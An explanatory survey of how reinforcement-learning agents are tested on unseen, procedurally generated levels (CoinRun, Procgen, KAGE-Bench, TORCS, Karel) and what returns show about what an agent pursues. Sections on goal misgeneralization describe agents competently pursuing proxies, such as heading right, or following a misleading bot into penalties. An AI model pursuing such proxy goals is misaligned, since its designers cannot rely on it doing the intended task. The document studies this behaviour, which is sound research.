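# What returns in unseen, procedurally generated environments show about whether an agent pursues its reward

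## What a test on unseen environments measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current frame, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, given what the agent has observed. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network.

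One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Researchers often give later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that an episode with rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ has the return

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.999 for CoinRun, a simple platform game they designed in which the only reward comes from collecting a coin. An optimal player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At that discount, a coin is worth about 95% of its full value after 50 steps and about 61% after 500, so faster routes give a higher discounted return.

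The agent learns from reward, without being shown the correct action. In a typical algorithm, the current policy plays many episodes. The algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return it had predicted, then adjusts the network so that actions that did better than predicted become more likely. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares this to teaching a dog to sit by rewarding it. A dog that has only been rewarded in the kitchen may have learned to sit only there, and an agent may similarly have learned behavior that works only in its training environments.

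Reward shapes an agent's policy during training, but the trained agent may or may not aim at it. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, and that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal for its own sake. But a later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of algorithms. Neither position settles what a particular agent will do in an environment it has never seen, so researchers need to test that.

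### Levels, generators and held-out return

Much reinforcement learning research has tested agents in the same environment they were trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give Atari games as an example in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and note that policies trained this way often perform badly after even slight changes to the environment. An agent may score highly on a familiar game by doing little more than repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

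Procedural generation is one way around this problem. A generator is a program that builds environments from random numbers. Each seed, an integer that fixes all the random choices, produces its own level. CoinRun has $2^{32}$ seeds, more than four billion. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which the generator sets each level's layout and graphics, and where and when enemies and other objects appear. But anything a generator's designers left constant is the same in every level. In CoinRun, the character always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right.

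The formal picture is a family of environments with an index. The standard mathematical model of a single environment, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a rule for the probability of the next state, and a reward function. Kirk and colleagues use a contextual version, which adds a context $c$ that stays constant within an episode and may affect the starting state, the dynamics, the appearance of the environment and the reward. In CoinRun the context is the seed, and fixing it gives one level. A distribution $p$ over contexts determines how often each level comes up. If $G(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $c$, the policy's average over the family is

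$$J(\pi, p) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\,[\,G(\pi, c)\,].$$

Training uses one distribution, $p_{\text{train}}$, and testing another, $p_{\text{test}}$. Under the usual protocol for Procgen's easy setting, training draws on a fixed set of 200 seeds and testing on all of them, which makes any overlap negligible. Held-out return is $J(\pi, p_{\text{test}})$, the average on levels that played no part in training. The generalization gap is the difference

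$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi, p_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi, p_{\text{test}}).$$

A test is zero-shot if the agent gets no further training on the test levels and no data from them beforehand. An agent with memory may still adapt within a single episode. In CoinRun the network receives only the picture on the screen, so at test time the agent does not receive the reward, and the experimenter uses it only to measure performance.

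The gap between training and test returns is easy to misread. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere, and Cobbe and colleagues attribute some of the small gaps in Procgen to poor scores in both training and testing. The gap is even harder to interpret if the test levels are easier or harder than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues suggest that someone choosing between two algorithms might still prefer the one with the lower held-out return if its gap is much smaller, because its performance after deployment is less likely to differ from its performance in training. They nonetheless advise relying mainly on test performance in well-described settings and using the gap as a supplement.

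Both numbers are averages of return, and neither holds any information about how the agent earned it.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

An unseen environment can come from the same distribution as the training environments or from a different one. In Procgen, the training seeds are a random sample of all seeds, so the test levels are new but come from the same distribution. When engineers train a robot in simulation and then run it in the physical world, the test environment comes from a different distribution, and researchers call this out-of-distribution testing.

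What a test on unseen environments measures depends on how much control the experimenter has over the generator. Kirk and colleagues observe that when the random seed is the only control, the experimenter can meaningfully vary only the number of training levels. Some benchmarks allow training on every seed except a few that the experimenter holds back. Kirk and colleagues would make this the minimum standard for all reinforcement learning, but they regard it as a weak test, because passing shows little about generalization except that the agent has not memorised its training levels. To measure how an agent copes with a change in one particular factor, someone has to label the generated levels or modify the generator to expose its settings.

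Other environments have explicit settings, which allow more kinds of test. Kirk and colleagues describe a simulated world with adjustable friction and gravity. In training, one of the two stays at 1 while the other ranges between 0.5 and 1. A test with friction at 0.5 and gravity at 1 stays within the conditions seen in training. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in an unfamiliar way, and a test with friction at 0.2 goes beyond the training range. The combined test is the instructive one because the agent has never been in a world where both values were low, so it had no chance to learn that they can vary independently.

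The positions of the coin and the right-hand wall are two factors of this kind. CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the wall, so no seed produces a level with the coin halfway along. Such a level would lie outside the training distribution even if every other detail were ordinary.

### What an agent pursues

Reward pursuit is behaviour that keeps tracking what is rewarded when the rewarded thing is moved or changed. This definition concerns only behaviour. Similarly, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well there. They don't require the system to represent the goal internally or "desire" it. The same behaviour can therefore be consistent with several goals at once.

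A proxy is a feature or goal that correlates with reward in training but may not elsewhere. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. A distinguishing level is one in which a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly and still earn less than the highest available return. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally.

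An agent can do badly in a new environment because its skills break down, which is a capability failure, or because it competently pursues something other than the reward, which is goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues illustrate both with a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from episode to episode, by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, its skills broke down and it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent's goal misgeneralized. It steered around every obstacle and followed the bot from one penalty to the next, although its observations included the negative rewards. Goal misgeneralization can also lead to a lower reward than a capability failure. An agent that did nothing,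 or acted at random, would usually have finished with a reward of 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the bot ended well below zero.

The line is harder to draw precisely than the example suggests. Langosco and colleagues require that the agent's path be better explained as the pursuit of some goal than as the output of an unoptimised mechanism, and that its reward be low. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define "low". In practice, a score has to be compared with another, such as the score of a policy that ignores the rewarded object.

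### Two policies with one score

Suppose that in a platform game like CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, collecting it earns 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns points. Suppose also that two policies run, jump and dodge equally well, but one heads for the coin and the other heads right. On the generator's levels, the two policies make the same moves because going right leads to the coin.

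An experimenter now tests both policies on 1,000 unseen levels. Each dies on 100 of them and collects the coin on the other 900, for an average return of 9.0 (leaving discounting aside). Each also averaged 9.0 in training, so each has a generalization gap of zero. By the usual standards, both have generalized perfectly. Testing on a million levels would estimate their shared average more precisely, but it would not separate them. Their returns are equal on each level, so their averages are equal under any distribution over those levels.

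The reward also gives the training algorithm no basis for choosing between the two policies, since both earn the same amount. Which one the network learns depends on which behaviour is easier for it to learn and on accidents such as its random starting weights. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for this situation, in which two goals produce indistinguishable behaviour in training but not outside it.

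Now the experimenter moves the coin to a random reachable spot in each of the 1,000 levels. The policy that goes to the coin still collects it on 900 levels, assuming the new spots are no more dangerous. The policy that goes right dies on 100 levels as before, runs into the coin by accident on 550, and reaches the right-hand wall without it on 350.

| Policy | Average return in training | Unseen levels, coin at the right end | Unseen levels, coin moved |
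|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Go right | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 |

The figure of 550 may look high, but agents often collect the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that when researchers moved the coin in the real game, a baseline agent that ignored it still collected it on 55.50% of levels. A return of 5.5 could therefore look like half-successful pursuit of the coin when the agent isn't pursuing it at all. The return alone doesn't rule out a capability failure either, since an agent that kept falling into pits might score the same. The experimenter has to record where each episode ended. Here the 350 arrivals at the wall show that the agent's skills are intact.

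An out-of-distribution test does not always distinguish a policy that seeks the coin from one that only goes right. If the experimenter repaints the background and leaves the coin where it was, the levels lie outside the training distribution, but the two policies still score alike, provided the new background does not confuse them. A test within the distribution can separate them if the generator produces levels on which they score differently. For example, Cobbe and colleagues built a variant of CoinRun that scatters several coins across platforms, so the agent must sometimes retrace its steps. A policy that only goes right would do poorly there in both training and testing.

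Moving the coin is an informative test of the policy, even if it seems a harsh way to grade the learning algorithm. Nothing in training indicated which of the two goals the designers intended, so it is fair to object to counting "go right" as an error. But the policy will still do one or the other once deployed, and its earlier score didn't show which.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests whether agents have stable goals in situations that training left open. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in randomly generated mazes, then placed them in new mazes that held two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The training objective did not constrain the agents' choices between these objects, so they could have chosen erratically. But a single score per object for each agent,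 fitted to part of the data, predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to guide the choices more strongly than colour.

That result also limits what moving the coin can show. An agent that passes the test does not simply go right, but it may go to anything round or anything yellow, and either policy would earn the full 9.0 in every column of the table. Each added change can rule out only the proxies that it separates from the reward.

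## CoinRun and Procgen: unseen levels from the same generator

Cobbe and colleagues, who designed CoinRun, wanted to know how many levels an agent must train on before it can play unseen ones. They trained nine agents that differed only in their training levels. Eight had fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth got a new level in every episode, about two million levels in total. Each agent trained for 256 million steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The researchers then tested each agent for 10,000 episodes on its training levels and 10,000 on unseen ones. They repeated the experiment five times, with new training sets each time.

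The agent trained on 100 levels completed 99.5% of them but only 66.8% of the unseen levels. It had overfit, meaning that it had learned things about its training levels that don't help on other levels. Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 training levels and a noticeable gap even at 16,000. They then repeated the experiment with a larger and deeper network. The table shows the percentage of levels each network completed.

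| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Larger network, training | Larger network, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small network's gap shrank by 31 percentage points as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, but about 10 of those points came from a lower training score. The larger network's gap shrank by almost 33 points, almost entirely because the agent got better at unseen levels. With 4,000 training levels, the larger network had a gap of about 2 points, compared with 12 for the small one, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on the network as well as the game.

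The number of training levels an agent needs to generalize also varies a good deal between games. In RandomMazes, where the agent sees only a small patch of the maze around it, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes completed 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed only when the agent was trained on about 128,000 mazes.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. They penalised large weights, switched off random parts of the network during training, covered patches of the image with random colours, and normalised the signals between layers. All of these improved performance on unseen levels, but making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them. These remedies make it harder for an agent to memorise particular levels, but they don't change the coin's position, which is at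 the right-hand end of every level.

### Sixteen games and one score

Procgen extended the same kind of test to 16 games, including a revised and harder CoinRun. In every game the agent sees a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses among 15 actions, some of which may do nothing. The generator varies the graphics and backgrounds in every game, along with features specific to each game. In Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese, it varies the layout and size of the maze. In Leaper, which resembles Frogger, it varies the number of lanes of road and river, and the timing of the cars and logs. In BigFish, where the player grows by eating smaller fish, it varies when and where the fish appear. The objects that earn reward and most of the rules stay the same from level to level.

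Each game has an easy and a hard setting. A hard game takes 200 million steps of training, or about 24 hours on a graphics processor. An easy game takes 25 million steps, or about 3 hours, which helps to explain why many later papers use the easy setting. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 200 training levels for the easy setting and 500 for the hard one. They chose 500 because agents begin to generalize at close to that number. Procgen agents therefore tend to overfit partly because the designers chose a training set small enough for overfitting to show.

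Raw returns differ in scale from game to game, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each return $R$ to a normalised return:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

The upper constant $R_{\max}$ is roughly the best achievable return. The lower constant $R_{\min}$ is the return of a policy trained with the screen masked. CoinRun's constants are 5 and 10, so a raw return of 8 normalizes to $(8-5)/(10-5) = 0.6$. In StarPilot, a space shooter whose constants on the hard difficulty setting are 1.5 and 35, the same raw return normalizes to about 0.19. The score for the whole suite is the average of the normalized returns across the games.

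CoinRun's lower constant of 5 is surprisingly high. A coin is worth 10, so an agent that can't see anything collects the coin on about half of all levels. Such an agent can't be aiming for the coin. Presumably it runs right and jumps, which works because the coin is always in the same direction. Normalising removes this part of the score.

### More levels, and a fixed sequence of them

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels in each game. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their returns on training levels and on unseen ones. Past a certain point, the return on the training levels also rose in many games as the set grew. This is unusual because in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, a larger training set is normally harder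 to fit, so training performance tends to fall.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, with what the agent learns on easy levels helping it on harder ones. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. In each of eight games, they trained PPO on a single difficult level where an agent acting at random would almost never find a reward. After 200 million steps, its average return was zero in all eight games.

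A rising training return is a sign that agents are learning something that carries over between levels. In CoinRun, this could be running right, since the coin is always at the right end of the level.

In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels instead of randomly chosen ones. Each episode began on the first level, the agent advanced only by completing the current level, and any failure ended the episode, roughly as in Atari games. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels, although they rarely got past the twentieth. Cobbe and colleagues then gave the same agents random sequences of levels, and performance collapsed. They conclude that the agents had learned almost nothing about the underlying distribution of levels. The training scores did not reveal this, because they had risen steadily.

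Larger networks helped across the Procgen suite, as they had in CoinRun. Doubling or quadrupling the network's width, which multiplies its parameters by about 4 or 16, made agents learn faster and raised their return on unseen levels. A small network that researchers often used for Atari games almost completely failed to train. Some low Procgen scores are therefore capability failures and don't show what the agent would pursue if it could play.

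### What the network looks at

Return can show that an agent has stopped memorising levels, but not what it has learned instead. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, looked inside networks trained on the original CoinRun. These networks choose actions and also predict future return, which in CoinRun amounts to the probability of completing the level. The researchers used attribution, which traces an output to the parts of the image that contributed to it, and grouped the network's internal signals into features that respond to particular things on the screen.

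An agent trained on 100 levels had features that responded to irrelevant background objects. Its predicted chance of success rose smoothly as the level went on, which suggests it had memorised how many steps remained. It completed about 63% of unseen levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed over 99%, and most of their features responded to objects that matter in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

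Two researchers rated how interpretable each network's features were, without being told how many levels it had trained on. Averaged over both researchers and two training runs, the share of interpretable features was 20% with 100 levels, 14% with 1,000 and 84% with 100,000. The ratings were very noisy. For one of the 100-level networks, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues describe these results as mainly illustrative.

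Hilton and colleagues propose the diversity hypothesis: a network usually develops interpretable features for an aspect of a game, such as its objects, if and only if the training levels vary enough in that aspect. CoinRun's generator varies the arrangement of objects, and the network's interpretable features detected objects. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the network's simplest features seemed to be mostly memorised combinations of colours. The researchers consider the hypothesis "highly unproven", but if it is right, the generator's design influences what the network learns to represent as well as its performance.

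The coin detector is weak evidence that the agent wants the coin, or even heads for it, because the attribution mostly concerned the network's prediction of success. The coin is always at the end, so seeing one means that the level is nearly over, which should raise the predicted chance of success even for a policy that only goes right. In one case the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin, and the predicted chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step.

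Intervention is stronger evidence than attribution. Hilton and colleagues edited a network's weights to make it partly blind to buzzsaws, and the share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. This shows that the policy relied on its buzzsaw detector. They did the same for enemies moving left. Blinding the network to the coin would have revealed more about what the agent pursues, because a policy that only goes right should play about as well without its coin detector.

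### Raising the score with 200 levels

By 2020 it was clear that more training levels would close the gap. A competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested how much engineers could achieve without adding levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. The organisers added four new games to Procgen's 16 and kept them hidden from the contestants. Teams submitted code rather than trained agents. In the final round, the organisers used each team's code to train a separate agent on each of the 20 games, with 200 levels and 8 million steps, then tested the agents on 1,000 randomly sampled levels.

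The hidden games tested whether a training method worked on games its designers couldn't tune it for. Every agent trained on the game it later played, so the results don't show whether an agent could transfer what it had learned to a new game.

With 200 training levels, the winning team's average normalised return was 0.61, against 0.20 for the organisers' PPO baseline. With unlimited levels, these scores were 0.77 and 0.37. The second-placed team scored 0.53 using the basic PPO algorithm, but penalised large weights, searched for better settings and changed the size of the network. This suggests that much of the difference between published methods could come from tuning. Learning quickly and generalizing from few levels also turned out to be different skills, since the contestant who came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200.

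The winning team's settings also include a penalty of 0.1 for actions that do nothing, so its agents trained on a slightly different reward from the one that determined their scores. Engineers often make such changes to speed up learning. An agent can therefore earn a high held-out return without having trained on exactly the reward that the test measures.

Another way to get more out of a fixed set of levels is to choose which ones the agent practises on. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) describes a method that estimates how much the agent could still learn from each level and replays the most promising levels more often. The training levels all still came from the ordinary generator. Compared with choosing levels at random, the method significantly reduced the generalization gap in 7 of Procgen's 16 games, and in 10 when combined with UCB-DrAC, which alters the images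 during training.

### Procgen scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2019 protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on the first 200 easy levels of each game and tests them on levels generated from later seeds. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) applies the same split to world models, networks that learn to predict how a game responds to the player's actions. The world models learn from recordings of play on 200 levels, and the agents are tested on unseen levels.

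*Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on all 16 games after 25 million steps. Its agent, HYPER++, represents what it sees in a curved space that suits tree-like structures. HYPER++ scored 0.40 on unseen levels, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary network with the paper's other improvements. These scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores zero. They aren't directly comparable to the competition winner's 0.61, which was an ordinary average over a different set of games, with zero set at the masked policy's score. HYPER++ may not be the best agent on the suite, but its score shows that learning from 200 levels remains difficult for a well-engineered recent method.

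Some Procgen scores are measured on the training levels rather than on held-out ones. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), for example, reports returns on the 200 training levels, so its scores are not comparable with another paper's results on unseen levels.

A more basic difficulty is knowing what counts as a low score. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compares agents with a policy that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability on the same levels. The clearest result comes from Heist, in which the player collects coloured keys to open locks and reach a gem worth 10 points, the only source of reward. After 25 million steps, agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels, compared with 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play. The agents had learned to complete more than two-thirds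 of their training levels, but this training didn't measurably help them on new ones. Keshari reads a similarly low return on unseen levels from Cobbe and colleagues' curves for Heist, so the result doesn't seem peculiar to this set-up.

CoinRun shows the opposite pattern in the same study. After 8 million steps the gap was only 0.02, because the agents had learned little on either set of levels. Their average return on unseen levels was 5.72, or 0.14 once normalised. That is clearly better than the 3.28 earned by random play, but only a little above the 5 points that Cobbe and colleagues' masked policy earned without seeing the screen.

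The way an agent picks its actions at test time can matter just as much. The network assigns a probability to each action, and the experimenter can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most probable action. In Miner, where the player digs for diamonds, Keshari's agents averaged 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play earned 1.17. The networks and levels were the same under both rules, but a reader who saw only the 0.60 might have concluded that the agents had learned nothing. A plausible cause of the low score is that an agent without sampling can repeat the same failing move forever. A team in the 2020 competition had noticed its agent getting stuck this way.

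Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that eleven evaluate agents on held-out levels. All eleven draw actions at random for agents of this type, but nine don't set this explicitly in their evaluation code. The measurements come from one independent researcher, who tested eight of the 16 games with small training budgets. The agents were weak, with an average normalised return of 0.19 on unseen levels after 8 million steps, so the exact numbers may not hold for better-trained agents. The comparison with random play takes only minutes, though, and both the gap and the held-out return are hard to interpret without it.

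### What a closed gap rules out

If an agent does as well on unseen levels as on its training levels, and both scores are far above those of random play and of a policy that can't see, the agent can't be relying on memorised levels. In CoinRun, this rules out a stored sequence of moves, a count of the steps left in a familiar level, and the use of particular background objects as landmarks. The fixed-sequence experiment and the 100-level agents showed that these problems do occur, and procedural generation is a good way to detect them.

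But equal returns on training and unseen levels don't show how an agent would behave if something the generator holds constant were to change. The agent trained on a new CoinRun level in every episode saw about two million levels, and the coin was at the far right in all of them.

Other Procgen games have similar constants. In Ninja, the rewarded mushroom is always at the end of the level. In Climber, the player earns reward by collecting stars, and the final platform always has one, so climbing to the top and collecting stars partly coincide. Jumper rewards the player only for reaching a carrot, and a compass on the screen always shows its direction and distance. An agent could complete unseen levels by following the compass without ever learning what a carrot looks like. The ordinary test levels can't show whether trained agents rely on any of these constants, so that would have to be tested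 another way.

Plunder comes closer to testing what an agent pursues. The player fires cannonballs at enemy ships and should avoid hitting friendly ones. The generator chooses which types of ship are friendly, and a sign in the corner of the screen shows the colour to aim for. An agent that always shot at red ships would do badly whenever red was the friendly colour, so a high return on unseen levels is evidence that the agent's targets change when the rewarded ships change. But the sign is always correct, so ordinary levels don't show what the agent would do if the sign pointed to one colour and the reward came from another.

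## Changes to the picture alone: scoreboards, backgrounds and KAGE-Bench

A low return on unseen levels may have nothing to do with what an agent pursues. An agent that plays from screen images can learn to rely on details that don't affect the game, such as a cloud or a timer, and then play badly when those details change. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, call this observational overfitting.

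They found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, where the character runs to the right through a scrolling landscape. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding horizontal progress, until the return reached 5,000, and then tested them on 11 other levels. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top-left corner. Sonic is deterministic, so when an agent repeats a practised run, the timer is a good guide to how far it has got.

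Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It reached 5,000 without ever seeing Sonic, the ground or an enemy. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average return on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Both gains are more than twice the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

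Covering the scoreboard removed only one of the available cues, and returns on unseen levels were still far below 5,000. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which correlate with progress too, because the scenery in a side-scrolling game slides backwards as the character moves forwards.

These agents used the scoreboard as a cue to time their moves, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they were pursuing it. The moves still took Sonic to the right, which earned the reward.

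Sonic's levels differ in layout as well as scenery, so Song and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which only the observation changes. The agent's observation has two parts,

$$o = (f(s),\, g_\theta(s)),$$

where $s$ is the true state of the environment. The function $f$ is the same on every level, while $g_\theta$ scrambles the state differently on each level $\theta$. In the simplest version the best action is a linear function of the state, and each part of the observation holds enough information to compute it. A policy trained on a single level can take a share $\alpha$ of its action from $f$ and the remaining $1-\alpha$ from $g_\theta$, and every value of $\alpha$ earns the same training return. Only $\alpha = 1$ works on all levels. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from a random start cannot remove the reliance on $g_\theta$,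 so some generalization gap is unavoidable.

This resembles the case of the two CoinRun policies that earn the same score, one by heading for the coin and the other by heading right. Those policies have different goals, and the training return doesn't show which one the agent has learned. Here the goal is the same for every $\alpha$, but the return doesn't show which part of the observation the agent uses.

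### Thirty-four changes to one game

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a two-dimensional platform game. Each visual feature can be changed separately while the physics and reward stay fixed. The agent sees one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and chooses among eight combinations of left, right and jump. The ground rises and falls in steps, so the agent sometimes has to jump.

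At the default settings, the agent earns 0.2 points for each pixel it advances beyond its furthest point so far. It loses 10 points for a jump, 5 for any step in which it makes no horizontal progress, and 0.1 for every step. An episode lasts 500 steps and counts as a success if the agent has travelled at least 490 pixels.

The benchmark has 34 pairs of settings, grouped into six axes. Each pair has one setting for training and one for testing, which differ in a single visual parameter. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents with PPO for 25 million steps, using a small convolutional network without memory. The table gives the average results for each axis.

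| Visual axis | Example of a change | Pairs | Success, training | Success, test | Distance lost | Return, training | Return, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent appearance | Teal circle to pink circle | 5 | 76% | 60% | 2.4% | −293 | −409 |
| Background | Black to purple | 10 | 90% | 42% | 30.5% | −118 | −936 |
| Distractors | Moving shapes added | 6 | 81% | 56% | 4.0% | −178 | −307 |
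| Effects | Spots of light added | 3 | 82% | 16% | 20.8% | −224 | −725 |
| Filters | Colour removed | 9 | 83% | 11% | 11.7% | −205 | −652 |
| Layout | Cyan platforms to red | 1 | 86% | 32% | 4.0% | −119 | −280 |

Of the axes, filters reduced the success rate most, while backgrounds reduced distance and return most. The "layout" axis changes only the colour of the platforms, so its name is slightly misleading.

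The averages also depend on which pairs the benchmark includes. After a pilot study, Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs to include both mild and severe cases. The background axis combines two very different groups. In the five pairs where agents trained on a plain black background, the success rate fell by 92% to 99% of its training value. In the other five, where agents trained on several colours or on one or more images, it fell by at most 19%. Agents trained on three background images did about as well on a new image (78%) as on the old ones (77%). This fits Hilton and colleagues' suggestion, from their study of CoinRun, that what a network learns to recognise depends on what varies in training.

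To estimate the best transfer a method could achieve, Cherepanov and colleagues recorded the highest value each run reached on each measure at any point in training. The scores are therefore somewhat inflated, and a run's best distance and best success rate may come from different versions of the agent.

### Attributing a loss to one change

A formal argument supports the design. Let $\xi$ stand for the visual settings, and let $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ be the probability that the game draws the picture $o$ when its true state is $s$. The policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ responds only to the picture. Its behaviour in a given state is therefore an average over the pictures that the state can produce:

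$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s).$$

Cherepanov and colleagues prove, for policies without memory, that playing $\pi$ under the settings $\xi$ gives the same sequence of states and actions, in distribution, as playing $\pi_\xi$ in the underlying game. If $J(\pi_\xi)$ is the expected return of $\pi_\xi$ in that game, the loss from changing $\xi$ to $\xi'$ is

$$J(\pi_\xi) - J(\pi_{\xi'}).$$

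The physics and the reward are the same in both terms, and only one visual parameter differs. The whole loss therefore comes from that parameter making the agent act differently in the same situations.

A test that changes several things at once doesn't allow this inference. A new Procgen seed can change the background, the platform layout and the enemies' positions together. Suppose an agent's return falls from 9 to 5 when both the background and the enemies change. The background might cause the whole loss, or the enemies might, or each change might be harmless alone and the loss appear only when an enemy is hard to see against the new background. Finding out would take two more tests, each with only one of the changes. Cherepanov and colleagues make this criticism of Procgen and several other benchmarks.

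KAGE-Bench changes one parameter at a time, so it cannot reveal losses that appear only when changes are combined. It shows which change caused a loss but not what went wrong inside the network.

### TORCS, Karel and Parking

Uncontrolled differences can also distort comparisons between methods. A programmatic policy is a short program, written in a restricted language, that chooses the agent's actions in place of a neural network. Several influential papers reported that such programs generalize better than networks to out-of-distribution tests. *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three of the benchmarks and attributes much of the advantage to uncontrolled experimental factors. An earlier version, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), describes the experiments in detail.

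In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the factor was speed. Neural drivers lapped their training track in 54 seconds, compared with 61 for the programs, but crashed on both of the new tracks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs coped with sharper turns simply because they drove more slowly. The reward at each moment was

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|,$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line. For a car pointing straight along the track this equals $V(\beta - |d|)$, so going faster pays only while the car is within $\beta$ of the centre line. Rajabpour and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0.5, which made speed less rewarding and precision more important. The average lap time on the training track rose to 77 seconds. Of the 13 drivers that learned to complete that track, 76% also completed the first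 new track and 69% the second. On a harder training track, all four drivers that learned to complete it also completed two new ones.

This supports the explanation, with some reservations. Another 17 drivers never learned the first training track, and 11 never learned the harder one. The results for $\beta = 1$ came from only three drivers, and Rajabpour and colleagues took them from the original paper, so the reward may not be the only difference between the two groups.

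In Karel, where a simulated robot moves around a grid, the main factor was what the agent could observe. The programs could check only the cells around the robot, while one of the neural agents in the original comparison saw the whole grid. That agent solved the small training mazes perfectly but scored zero on 100-by-100 grids. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the local view plus the robot's last action. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the large grids in four of the five tasks, but its score fell from 0.59 to 0.04 in the fifth, Harvester.

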